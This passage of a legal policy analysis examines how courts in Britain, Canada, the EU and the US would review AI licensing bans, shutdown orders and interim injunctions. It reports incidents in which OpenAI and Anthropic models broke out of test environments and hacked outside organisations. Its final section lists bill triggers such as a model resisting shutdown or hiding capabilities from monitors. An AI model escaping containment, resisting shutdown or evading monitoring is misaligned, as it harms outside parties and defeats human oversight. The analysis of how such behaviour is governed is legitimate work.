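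In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the bank won in the UK Supreme Court by five votes to four. According to the court's own summary, the majority found that the risk came with banking in general and was no greater at Bank Mellat than at comparable banks, so singling it out was arbitrary. The dissenters thought ministers deserved wide latitude and had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks alone.

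If officials in Britain shut down a developer's model and left equally capable rival models on sale, the developer would cite *Bank Mellat* first. The bank won that case because it had been treated unequally, without any proof of a bad motive. In the United States, unequal treatment of this kind is mainly useful as evidence of retaliation.

### How this differs from American scrutiny and reasonableness review

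American judges first choose a level of scrutiny, and that choice often determines the outcome. Judges applying proportionality ask the same four questions about every limit on a right, but how strictly they apply them depends on how important the right is, how severe the limit is, and how well placed a court is to judge the matter.

Strict scrutiny also has no separate fair balance step. Suppose a ban on all large training runs were the only way to prevent a serious but survivable kind of cyberattack. An American court that accepted this could uphold the ban under strict scrutiny, because the aim would be compelling and no narrower measure would work. A British or Canadian court could still strike it down if the harm to people's rights outweighed the ban's benefits.

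The protected rights also differ. The Canadian Charter does not protect property, but the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds Britain and 45 other countries, protects companies' possessions. A British court would therefore apply proportionality, often leniently, to business rules that an American court would test only for a rational basis.

If a measure limits no protected right, a British or Canadian company usually has to rely on ordinary reasonableness review. A British judge then overturns a decision on its substance only if it was irrational, while a Canadian judge asks whether the government's reasons are coherent and fit the law and the facts. Proportionality review is more demanding. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) explains that a court may find a measure disproportionate even if the minister considered everything relevant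 and reached a rational decision. The minister still chooses the measure, and the judge decides only whether it is lawful.

### A licensing ban, question by question

Suppose a British minister, under a statute broad enough to allow it, bans anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power without a licence. A developer that has bought chips for a large training run sues.

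The developer first has to show that the ban limits a right. It would probably succeed under the Convention, because the chips are its possessions and the ban controls how it may use them, though the profits it hoped to earn would not count as a possession. In Canada it would have to argue that training is expression. Canadian courts define expression broadly, as any activity that "conveys or attempts to convey meaning", but the developer would still have to say what meaning a training run conveys.

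The government would have little trouble showing a proper aim, since preventing mass deaths is as important an aim as any. But how the minister describes that aim affects the later stages of the test. A ban on all large training runs looks excessive if the aim is to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. The broader aim of preventing any AI catastrophe makes milder measures look inadequate, but it gives the minister more to prove.

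On rational connection, the minister would argue that larger runs tend to produce more capable models. The developer would reply that this connection weakens quickly as training methods improve. At the 3- to 60-fold yearly gains that Barnett cites, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today might take between about 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year, well below a threshold set at today's level. The developer could add that companies abroad would keep training. A court would probably still find a connection, because a measure need not solve the whole problem to be useful.

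The serious dispute would be over whether requiring a licence to train is the least intrusive means. The developer could propose milder rules, such as reporting large training runs in advance, protecting the weights from theft, testing models before release, or exempting models built for weather forecasting or protein design. It could also point to the EU, which regulates the same companies without requiring a licence to train.

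The government's best answer is that tests before release come too late if a model is already dangerous in the laboratory. It can now cite the incidents of summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during security testing and broke into other organisations' computers. The developer would say that those incidents justify rules on how laboratories contain their tests, not a requirement to get permission before training. That seems right for the incidents known so far, but it would be less convincing if officials could show that no available containment would hold the next generation of models.

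The outcome would then depend largely on how effective a milder rule has to be. Under Lord Reed's wording, it must not "unacceptably" compromise the aim. For an ordinary harm, a court might accept a rule that was 90% as effective. A government would argue that no loss of protection is acceptable when the harm is a catastrophe. But if judges always agreed, no milder measure would be enough, and this part of the test would place no limit on the government.

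The fair balance question partly resolves that problem, because the aim counts only to the extent that the measure advances it. A minister would have to say how much a British ban reduces the danger of human extinction while other countries permit the same training, rather than simply weigh extinction against one company's losses. The reduction might be slight. The effect on developers depends on the ban's design. A ban with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and exemptions for harmless models burdens them far less than one that lets officials refuse licences as they please. The more limited ban would have a good chance in a British court, where the discretionary one would be at real risk.

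### Canada and the convoy protests

In early 2022 protesters against COVID-19 rules filled central Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, the first use of the Act since Parliament passed it in 1988. Regulations banned people from taking part in assemblies likely to breach the peace, and an Economic Order required banks to freeze the accounts of those who did. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

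In *Canadian Constitution Foundation v Attorney General of Canada*, Mosley (2024) declared both the emergency and the measures unlawful. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) unanimously agreed on 16 January.

The declaration failed under reasonableness review, before any question of proportionality arose. The Act requires reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to the security of Canada, which in this case meant "serious violence" for political ends. The judges agreed that the cabinet has wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency once the statutory conditions are met, but they treated the conditions themselves as objective. They held that neither economic harm nor making critical infrastructure unusable without damaging it was serious violence. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), whose author assisted lawyers for one of the challengers, quotes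 the central passages.

On this reading, an AI-driven cyberattack that shut down payment systems for a week without physically harming anyone might not count as "serious violence". The Canadian government could rely on other parts of the definition, such as espionage or sabotage, but it would need evidence for those. The Act would also be a poor basis for a lasting licensing ban, because it defines a national emergency as temporary, and a public order emergency expires after 30 days unless Parliament approves an extension.

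Canada's security service had concluded that the protests did not threaten national security. The cabinet did not have to agree, but the court said the assessment deserved substantial weight and faulted ministers for acting before anyone had produced a second one. A minister who shut down an AI model after the state's own testing institute had found it safe would need a better record than the Canadian cabinet had.

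The regulations failed the *Oakes* test, mainly because less intrusive means were available. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that clearing the blockades was a pressing aim, and no one seriously disputed that the regulations were rationally connected to it. But the government could have limited them to Ontario and Alberta, or exempted peaceful protesters. Ontario and Nova Scotia had already banned blocking roads without banning attendance at a protest. The federal regulations covered even someone who brought food to a person standing quietly on Parliament Hill.

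The government argued that its measures fell within a range of reasonable options and that judges should not second-guess them with hindsight. The court replied that a milder option has to work well enough, but not necessarily as well as the one chosen. It also relied on what ministers knew at the time. The Emergencies Act itself lets the government declare an emergency in only part of the country, so ministers could have identified that option without hindsight.

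A developer with a harmless protein model resembles the peaceful protester, because a computing threshold would cover both that developer and a company building an autonomous hacking system. A Canadian court would ask why the government had not exempted the harmless model.

The ruling on the bank freezes is less helpful to AI companies. The court held that freezing an account was not a "seizure" under the Charter because the Charter's protection against seizure concerns privacy, not property. The Economic Order was unlawful because it also made banks give customers' financial information to the police without a warrant. Police had told some banks to "leverage the news" to work out whom the order covered. On this reasoning, a company whose chips the government seized would have little to argue under the Charter unless officials also searched what was on them.

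The lower courts' rulings are not final, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists deadlines for written arguments running to 10 May 2027 but no hearing date. A public inquiry had concluded in early 2023 that the government met the legal standard, according to Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026). The government argues that the lower courts asked, with hindsight, whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that an emergency existed, when they should have asked whether officials reasonably concluded that one did, given the information they had at the time. If it wins on that point, Canadian courts' review of a declared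 AI emergency would become considerably more deferential.

### Britain: lockdown and sanctions

British courts were much more lenient in reviewing pandemic restrictions. Simon Dolan, a businessman, challenged the first national lockdown in England, which closed businesses and confined people to their homes unless they had a reasonable excuse to leave. In *Dolan v Secretary of State for Health* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a 1984 public health law gave the health secretary the power to impose it. The court refused to let the human rights claims go to a full hearing. It considered the rules proportionate, noted that the "reasonable excuse" exception left room for people's rights, and thought that balancing the competing interests was a political judgement for ministers, who answer to Parliament. The government had also repealed the rules by then.

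The case would help a minister who acted quickly against an AI system, but only if a statute as broad as the 1984 one authorised the action. The 1984 law concerns infection and contamination, so it would not cover an AI model. A proposed amendment to another law would, however, create a British shutdown power. If Parliament itself enacted a licensing ban, judges could not strike it down. They could only declare it incompatible with the Convention and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

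*Shvidler v Foreign Secretary* (2025) is now the leading British case on how far judges should defer to ministers. After Russia invaded Ukraine, ministers froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen and businessman. They also detained a yacht, the *Phi*, whose ultimate owner was a Russian with no known political role. Legal challenges to both measures failed, Shvidler's by four votes to one.

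In the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler (Appellant) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the majority said that a court must decide for itself whether a measure is proportionate. But it gave ministers a "wide margin of appreciation", or broad latitude, because they are responsible for foreign policy and know more about it. To establish a rational connection, the government had to show only that each sanction made a "plausible contribution" to the combined effect of all of them. The majority suggested that freezing Shvidler's assets would signal to others that associating with the Russian elite has consequences. The effect on his family was severe and open-ended, but officials could license spending on basic needs.

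Lord Leggatt thought the government had shown no rational connection between Shvidler's assets and the war. Shvidler, a British citizen, needed official permission to buy food with his own money anywhere in the world. Leggatt also objected to deference on the fair balance question in particular, because he thought judges are "abdicating their responsibility" if they accept the government's opinion that it has balanced a person's rights fairly.

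*Shvidler* would help a minister answer the objection that a British licensing ban achieves little while other countries keep training models. If several allied governments imposed similar bans, each ban would need to make only a plausible contribution to the shared aim. A minister acting alone would find that argument harder to use. The case for giving ministers latitude would be weaker than in *Shvidler*, because the majority there relied on ministers' superior knowledge of foreign affairs, and the government may know less than the developer about what a model can do.

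### Derogation and hearings in Europe

Article 15 of the European Convention lets a state derogate from, or formally suspend, some of its obligations "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the situation "strictly" requires, and it must notify the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the treaty. It may never suspend certain rights, including the ban on torture.

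Britain derogated after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2004 eight of nine judges in the House of Lords, then the highest British court, accepted that there was an emergency. But the court ruled against the detentions because British suspects could be just as dangerous and remained free. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009, and added that a state need not wait for disaster before acting. A government worried about AI would cite that point. But the danger must be actual or imminent, and a fear of models that nobody has built yet would stretch that requirement.

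A government might not need to derogate for any of the three test measures. The Convention already allows proportionate limits on property and expression, and Britain went through the pandemic without derogating, although about ten other states did. Derogation would be more useful for measures such as detaining people without trial.

The EU has its own Charter of rights and its own courts in Luxembourg, and Article 15 of the Convention does not suspend EU law. In 2001 the EU froze the funds of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a United Nations committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. No one told him why. In *Kadi v Council* (2008), the Court of Justice held that the UN listing did not excuse the EU from respecting basic rights. It annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi because he had been unable to defend himself or get effective review, which also made the limit on his property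 unjustified.

The Court accepted that warning Kadi would have defeated the purpose of the freeze, since he could have moved the money. But the authorities had to give him reasons at the time of the freeze or soon afterwards. When they froze his funds again, the Court ruled for him a second time in 2013. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis, which the authorities have to prove. If the authorities will not disclose evidence even to the court, judges must decide without it.

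*Bank Mellat* was stricter about timing. By six votes to three, the British judges held that the Treasury should have heard the bank before acting, because there was no practical difficulty in hearing it. A compute seizure is closer to *Kadi*, since someone could copy the model weights and hide them after a warning. *Bank Mellat* is the closer precedent for a shutdown order, because a day's notice would not let a developer make a public model harder to switch off. The government could still skip the hearing if criminals were using the model in the meantime.

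### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act already gives officials something close to a shutdown power. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties through its AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

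The Commission's powers increase in severity, starting with the power to demand documents under Article 91. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and require access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, called this last power the most striking.

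Article 93 calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so it would apply to any leading laboratory.

The Act does not let the Commission seize chips or require a licence to train a model, and a recall would cover only the EU market. Within those limits, the Commission's legal position is much stronger than that of the US officials who acted in June 2026, because its lawyers could cite an article that mentions withdrawing a model, whereas Howard Lutnick had to argue that answering a prompt was an export.

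The Act also includes some safeguards that the June order lacked. The Commission may request only measures that are "necessary and appropriate", so a developer could argue that a measure is disproportionate. The Commission must normally give its reasons and allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, although in urgent cases it can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

A developer could challenge a recall in the General Court, the EU's lower court, usually within about two months, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. EU judges tend to defer on complex technical questions and look for obvious errors. But since a 2005 case about a merger of packaging companies, they have also had to check that the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and that it supports the conclusion. This resembles good American review of an agency's record.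 The Court of Justice has full power over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. The precautionary principle would let the Commission act before the science on a danger was settled, which makes a recall easier to defend in Luxembourg than a similar order would be in Washington.

No court is known to have ruled on any of these powers. The Commission has started with the milder ones. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of some of the most advanced models and to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An official had earlier told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

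### The expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test may come from the incidents of summer 2026. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during security evaluations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that a testing partner had mistakenly given Claude real internet access.

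The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers. As of 5 December 2026, the Commission had neither announced formal proceedings nor imposed a penalty.

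The companies' most obvious defence is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. That is a bold reading, because a model that escapes has not been put on sale. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. That argument would be strongest for a model already on the market when the company tested it.

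Even if the Commission proved a breach, proportionality would make a recall hard to justify. The harm came from how the companies ran their tests, and taking a model away from customers would not fix that. An order to contain tests properly, backed by a fine, would be milder and more effective.

### Comparing things that have no common scale

Lord Leggatt's deeper objection in *Shvidler* was to the idea of a fair balance. He argued that it assumes a common measure for benefits to society and harm to one person, and that no such measure exists. The American judge Antonin Scalia made the same point in 1988, when he compared such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Lord Leggatt also thought that rights exist to limit what a government may do to someone for the general good, so weighing them against the general good defeats their purpose.

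The *Shvidler* majority accepted that the two sides have no common unit, but thought that judges had to decide between them anyway. Public Law for Everyone doubts that Leggatt's alternative, asking whether a measure is "just" given its effects and the reasons for it, differs much in practice. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gives a fuller reply in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*. He argues that judges do not need exact units because they can usually say whether an interference is light, moderate or serious, and grade the reasons for it in the same way. Most people can see, for example, that making tobacco companies print health warnings is a light interference for a serious reason.

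Alexy's scale works less well for AI, because an alleged catastrophe would always rank at the top. His second rule helps by requiring a more certain factual basis for more serious interference. An indefinite ban on training would therefore need much firmer evidence than a brief shutdown, which could rest on a plausible fear. Somebody still has to decide how much certainty is enough, but the rule keeps the size of the feared disaster from deciding every case.

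### Whether judges soften the test in a crisis

The other common criticism is that proportionality becomes weak when people need it most. *Dolan* and *Shvidler* both support this, as does an older British case, *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941). A wartime regulation let the home secretary detain people if he had "reasonable cause" to think them dangerous. The majority held that he only had to believe in good faith that he had such cause, so Robert Liversidge lost. Lawyers now admire Lord Atkin's dissent.

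*Bank Mellat*, *Kadi* and the convoy rulings all went against governments that had cited security, but they came so late that they give defenders of the test weaker support. Bank Mellat waited more than three and a half years for its victory, and Kadi nearly seven. The first convoy judgment came almost two years after a nine-day emergency. Administrative Law Matters, which welcomed the convoy decision, conceded that the emergency had long passed by then.

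A better defence is that a judge who wants to defer has to say at which of the four questions she is doing so and why, and others can then challenge that step. Leggatt could identify exactly where he thought the case against Shvidler failed. Ministers also know in advance that a court may ask which milder measures they considered. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a ban on tobacco advertising partly because the government had refused to disclose its own studies of the alternatives. A government that banned AI training and kept its assessment of milder options secret would run the same risk.

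## Interim orders and the cost of delay

An AI developer cannot wait as long for a final judgment as Bank Mellat did. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days, so a developer under a shutdown order needs a judge to suspend the order within days or weeks.

These early rulings are meant only to preserve the status quo until a court can consider the case fully, as the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* explains, but they often decide the outcome. Carolyn Shapiro, a law professor in Chicago, told Bloomberg Law that for many people "this is it".

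### Injunctions and stays

The Navy trains sailors off southern California with sonar, which conservation groups said injured whales and dolphins. A trial judge ordered it to turn the sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reduce the power in certain sea conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) lifted both restrictions. A challenger who wants a preliminary injunction must show that:

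1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. the balance of hardships favours it;
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

Harm is irreparable if a later judgment cannot make up for it. The lower courts had required only a possibility of such harm, a standard the Supreme Court thought too lenient. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, would have accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the legal case was very strong. Brown and Fazio point out that the majority never directly addressed this "sliding scale", and some appeals courts still use a version of it.

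Lost income is usually not irreparable harm, because a court can award damages later. But the federal government is immune from most claims for damages, and the takings clause may not require it to compensate a developer for a shutdown order. A developer has a stronger argument for an injunction now if it is less likely to recover its losses later.

Under *Winter*, a challenger must show that its harm is likely, while judges must defer to senior officers' "specific, predictive judgments" about how an injunction would affect military readiness. The justices also said that military interests do not always prevail. The Navy's officers had explained in sworn statements why each restriction would spoil the training. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 gave no such explanation, so his department would have had to supply one in court.

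The Navy was accused of failing to write a full environmental report. The Court went further and said that even a final ruling against the Navy would not justify stopping the exercises while it wrote one. A developer that won only on procedure could be treated the same way. The judge might order officials to produce the missing findings and leave the model switched off until they did.

A stay suspends an order or judgment, whereas an injunction directs a person's conduct. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a man facing deportation to Cameroon asked for a stay during his appeal. Under the opinion, a court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he will probably win, whether he will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. When the government opposes the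 stay, harm to the government and the public interest count as one factor.

The Court did not consider deportation an irreparable harm in itself, because a person who wins the appeal can come back. The government could make the same argument about shutting down a model, since the developer can switch it on again after winning. The developer would reply that its customers may have moved to a rival by then.

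A government that loses at trial can also ask for a stay to keep its measure in force during the appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* found that the Supreme Court favoured the Trump administration in 21 of 27 interim orders between January 2025 and January 2026. The figure overstates the administration's chances in any given case, because government lawyers choose which defeats to take to the Court. Vladeck, in *Why the Supreme Court Keeps Granting Stays to President Trump*, accepts that this selection is part of the explanation, but thinks most of the justices have also effectively stopped balancing the harms. If he is right, a developer's losses during an appeal would count for less at the Supreme Court than *Nken* suggests.

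### Whom an injunction protects

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to stop recognising some children born in the United States as citizens. Several judges blocked the order for everyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress has given the courts. SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025) explains that a judge may give "complete relief" to the plaintiffs but may not issue an injunction broader than that requires.

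An injunction may still benefit other people incidentally. The Court gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music. A judge can protect the plaintiff only by ordering the neighbour to turn it off, which helps the whole street. If Anthropic had won an injunction against the June order, all its customers would have benefited in the same way, because the company could have served them. An injunction won by Legion might have covered Legion alone, because Anthropic could have switched Fable on for just that account.

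A licensing ban is harder to stop with one lawsuit. If a single developer won an injunction, it could train without a licence, but its competitors could not unless they sued too. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) lists the routes to broader relief that the CASA decision left open. The most useful would be the APA, under which courts have long set aside unlawful agency rules for everyone. The majority expressly declined to rule on that practice. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that challengers may ask a judge to set aside a new agency rule provisionally, according to Just Security. But the APA route is unavailable for most export controls and for orders the president signs himself.

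A class action is another option, and four justices in *CASA* expected judges to protect a proposed class before certifying it. Customers of a banned model could probably form a class. The developers subject to a licensing ban might be too few, since a class must be so large that joining everyone as a plaintiff is impracticable, but they could sue together.

Narrower relief has already affected importers. In 2026 the trade court blocked a replacement set of tariffs, but only for the parties covered by its injunctions, which included the state of Washington, a spice importer and a toy company. Subject to Inquiry (2026) reports that on 11 June an appeals court let the government collect the tariffs from those parties too while its appeal was pending.

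### Posner's formula

Judge Richard Posner put the choice into algebra in a dispute over surgical staplers. A manufacturer had dropped its American distributor, which won a preliminary injunction restoring the contract. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge deciding in haste should choose the course that minimises the cost of being wrong. She should grant the injunction only if

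P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the challenger will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the challenger if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the other side if she wrongly grants it. Harm to third parties counts too, so in an AI case the danger to the public belongs in Hd.

Suppose a developer has a 70% chance of winning and would lose $1 billion while its model was off the market. The left side is 0.7 × $1 billion, or $700 million. The right side is 0.3 × Hd, which reaches $700 million when Hd is about $2.3 billion. The judge should suspend the shutdown order only if the expected harm to the public is below that figure.

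Now suppose officials say that the model has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the right side is $1.5 billion, and the developer loses its motion even though it would probably win the case. To win the motion, it would need a chance of winning the case above about 83%.

With the developer's figures unchanged, the probability that officials need falls as the claimed disaster grows:

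| Claimed loss | Probability above which the order stays in force |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.23%, or about 1 in 430 |
| $10 trillion | 0.023%, or about 1 in 4,300 |
| $100 trillion | 0.0023%, or about 1 in 43,000 |

Nobody can distinguish a risk of 1 in 43,000 from one of 1 in a million by testing a chatbot. If a government can claim any loss it likes and no one examines how likely that loss is, the government will always win. Johnson saw the same problem in the collider suits, but here it benefits the government.

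A judge can avoid that result by asking how much danger the suspension itself would add. If rival models already offer attackers the same help, restoring this one adds little. The judge can also count only the risk that arises during the case. If the 0.5% risk is spread evenly over five years and the case will take six months, the risk during the case is 0.05%. The expected harm is then $500 million and the right side falls to $150 million, so the developer gets its injunction.

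The formula also assumes, debatably, that the public danger should be multiplied by 0.3, the chance that the order is lawful. A model is just as dangerous if the official who banned it lacked the power to do so, and a judge who worried about that would count the whole $5 billion. *Winter* comes close to this, since the Court denied relief without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. The argument for the discount is that Congress decides which dangers officials may act against, and a judge who ignores a statute's limits whenever the danger is great gives officials a power that Congress withheld.

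No court has to follow the formula. Posner described it as a short statement of the familiar factors, which judges usually cannot quantify, and not as a new legal standard. *Winter* requires a challenger to satisfy all four parts of its test. The formula is still a useful check on a judge's reasoning because it shows that she cannot weigh a catastrophe without some view of its probability.

### When neither mistake can be undone

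The calculation for a six-month case assumes that the judge can restore the order if the government wins. That holds for a model running on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights the developer has published, because nobody can recall the copies. The danger from published weights continues after the case ends, so Hd should include the full five-year risk. On the illustrative figures, the judge should let the company resume its hosted service but not publish the weights.

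A long shutdown can also have permanent effects, because a start-up with one product may run out of money before trial. Posner counted the destruction of a business as a real cost, but not everything its shareholders lose. Bankruptcy mostly divides what is left among creditors. The loss to society is the legal expense plus any value the firm had as a working whole beyond that of its parts. If a failed AI company's chips and engineers move to a competitor, much of their value survives.

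Large developers have a harder time showing this kind of harm. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic in force. Weighing the harms to each side, the court described Anthropic's as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

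In private disputes, a party that wins a preliminary injunction normally posts a bond to compensate the other side if the injunction proves wrong. The stapler distributor posted $5 million. A bond would be of little use here because no developer could post one large enough to cover a trillion-dollar disaster. Conditions are more practical. A judge could let a model return with extra filters, restrict it to identified customers, or uphold the shutdown for two weeks and require the government to bring its evidence by then.

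### Three measures and how long they lasted

| Measure | Began | First ruling against it | Ended | Result of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 30 April, stayed the same day | 2 June 1952, by the Supreme Court | The government held the mills for 55 days |
| Emergency tariffs | February 2025 | 28 May 2025, stayed the next day | 20 February 2026, by the Supreme Court | Importers paid about $166 billion |
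| Fable and Mythos shutdown | 12 June 2026 | None | 30 June 2026, by the government | 18 days, no ruling |

The steel companies and the importers both won in the trial court but had to wait for relief because an appeals court suspended each ruling within a day. The steel case moved faster mainly because the Supreme Court took it before the appeals court ruled.

The Federal Circuit extended its short stay in the tariff case on 10 June 2025 (Thompson Hine, 2025). The Justice Department had argued that continuing trade talks outweighed the losses of the small businesses that sued (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Tariffs Can Stay in Effect Longer, Appeals Court Says*, 2025). On 29 August the same court held that the tariffs were unlawful (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*), but the government kept collecting them until the Supreme Court ruled.

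The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* puts the total at more than $200 billion, but the customs agency's filings give the lower figure in the table. *Trump administration certifies nearly $100B in tariff refunds after court rulings* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agency had certified refunds of about $100 billion, or 60%, by 31 July 2026. Some importers can get their money only by suing, and Troutman Pepper Locke warn that the first deadlines expire in February 2027. Refunds also don't cover lost sales, abandoned investments and damaged relationships with suppliers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Presents Update on its Tariff Refund Plan* (2026), by one of the challengers' lawyers, calls the stay a mistake for that reason.

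The government can refund a tariff with interest, but an AI developer would have nothing comparable to reclaim after a shutdown. Even on the steel timetable, a shutdown would have taken up about two thirds of the 84 days that Fable 5 was Anthropic's current version. On the tariff timetable, it would have lasted more than four times as long as that whole period.

### If officials disobey

An injunction usually names agencies and officials rather than the president, whom courts are very reluctant to enjoin directly. The steel companies, for example, sued the commerce secretary. In March 2026, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic an injunction. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* bound the agencies, their officers and employees, and anyone acting in concert with them. A subordinate who carried out the banned policy on the president's instructions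 would therefore violate the order.

A judge who suspects disobedience normally starts by demanding written reports and sworn testimony. If that fails, she can hold officials in contempt. Civil contempt pressures someone to comply, through daily fines or detention that ends when he complies, while criminal contempt punishes past defiance. If the Justice Department declines to prosecute criminal contempt, the judge can appoint a private lawyer to do it.

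These powers are weaker against the government than they look. The marshals who enforce court orders report to the attorney general. The Supreme Court held in 1925 that a president can pardon criminal contempt, although it suggested that civil contempt is different. In a 2018 article on decades of such disputes, the law professor Nicholas Parrillo found that higher courts almost always overturned fines or imprisonment imposed on federal agencies and their officials. He thought a contempt finding still had force because officials and their lawyers dread the disgrace. That restraint depends on officials caring about their standing with judges. In April 2025 Judge James Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt over deportation flights to El Salvador, but appeals then delayed his inquiry for months.

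An interim order would be easiest to enforce if it suspended a shutdown order. The developer could then switch the model back on without any help from officials, who would need a court to punish the company. The company's main worry would be losing on appeal. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens argued that an injunction does not protect people from later penalties for what they did while it was in force. Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed, and the Court did not decide the point. Since Lutnick's letter threatened criminal penalties, a cautious developer would ask the judge to address the risk of later punishment before restoring access.

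If a court suspended a licensing ban, a developer could start training, provided its chip suppliers and cloud companies would rely on the ruling. The owner of seized compute depends much more on the government's cooperation, because officials already hold the machines and someone has to order the officials to leave.

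## Court review in proposed AI shutdown laws

A legislature could settle many of these disputes in advance by passing a statute that both grants a shutdown power and sets out how courts review its use. Members of Congress and the British Parliament tried to do this in 2026.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July (Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs from several parties had proposed adding a shutdown power to a cyber security bill. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the text. Neither proposal would let a government license training or take possession of chips.

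The table compares the main clauses of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with those of the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of State |
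| What it covers | Models that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Data centres, and AI systems they make available to many people or to essential services |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that AI helped to compromise a network, creating a catastrophic risk |
| Limit on the measure | Proportionate to the incident | None stated |
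| Appeal to the official | Within 48 hours; decision within five days | None |
| Court | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | High Court, for some powers only |
| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order | Criminal offence to breach the duties on data centres |

### The American bill

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

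- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing.

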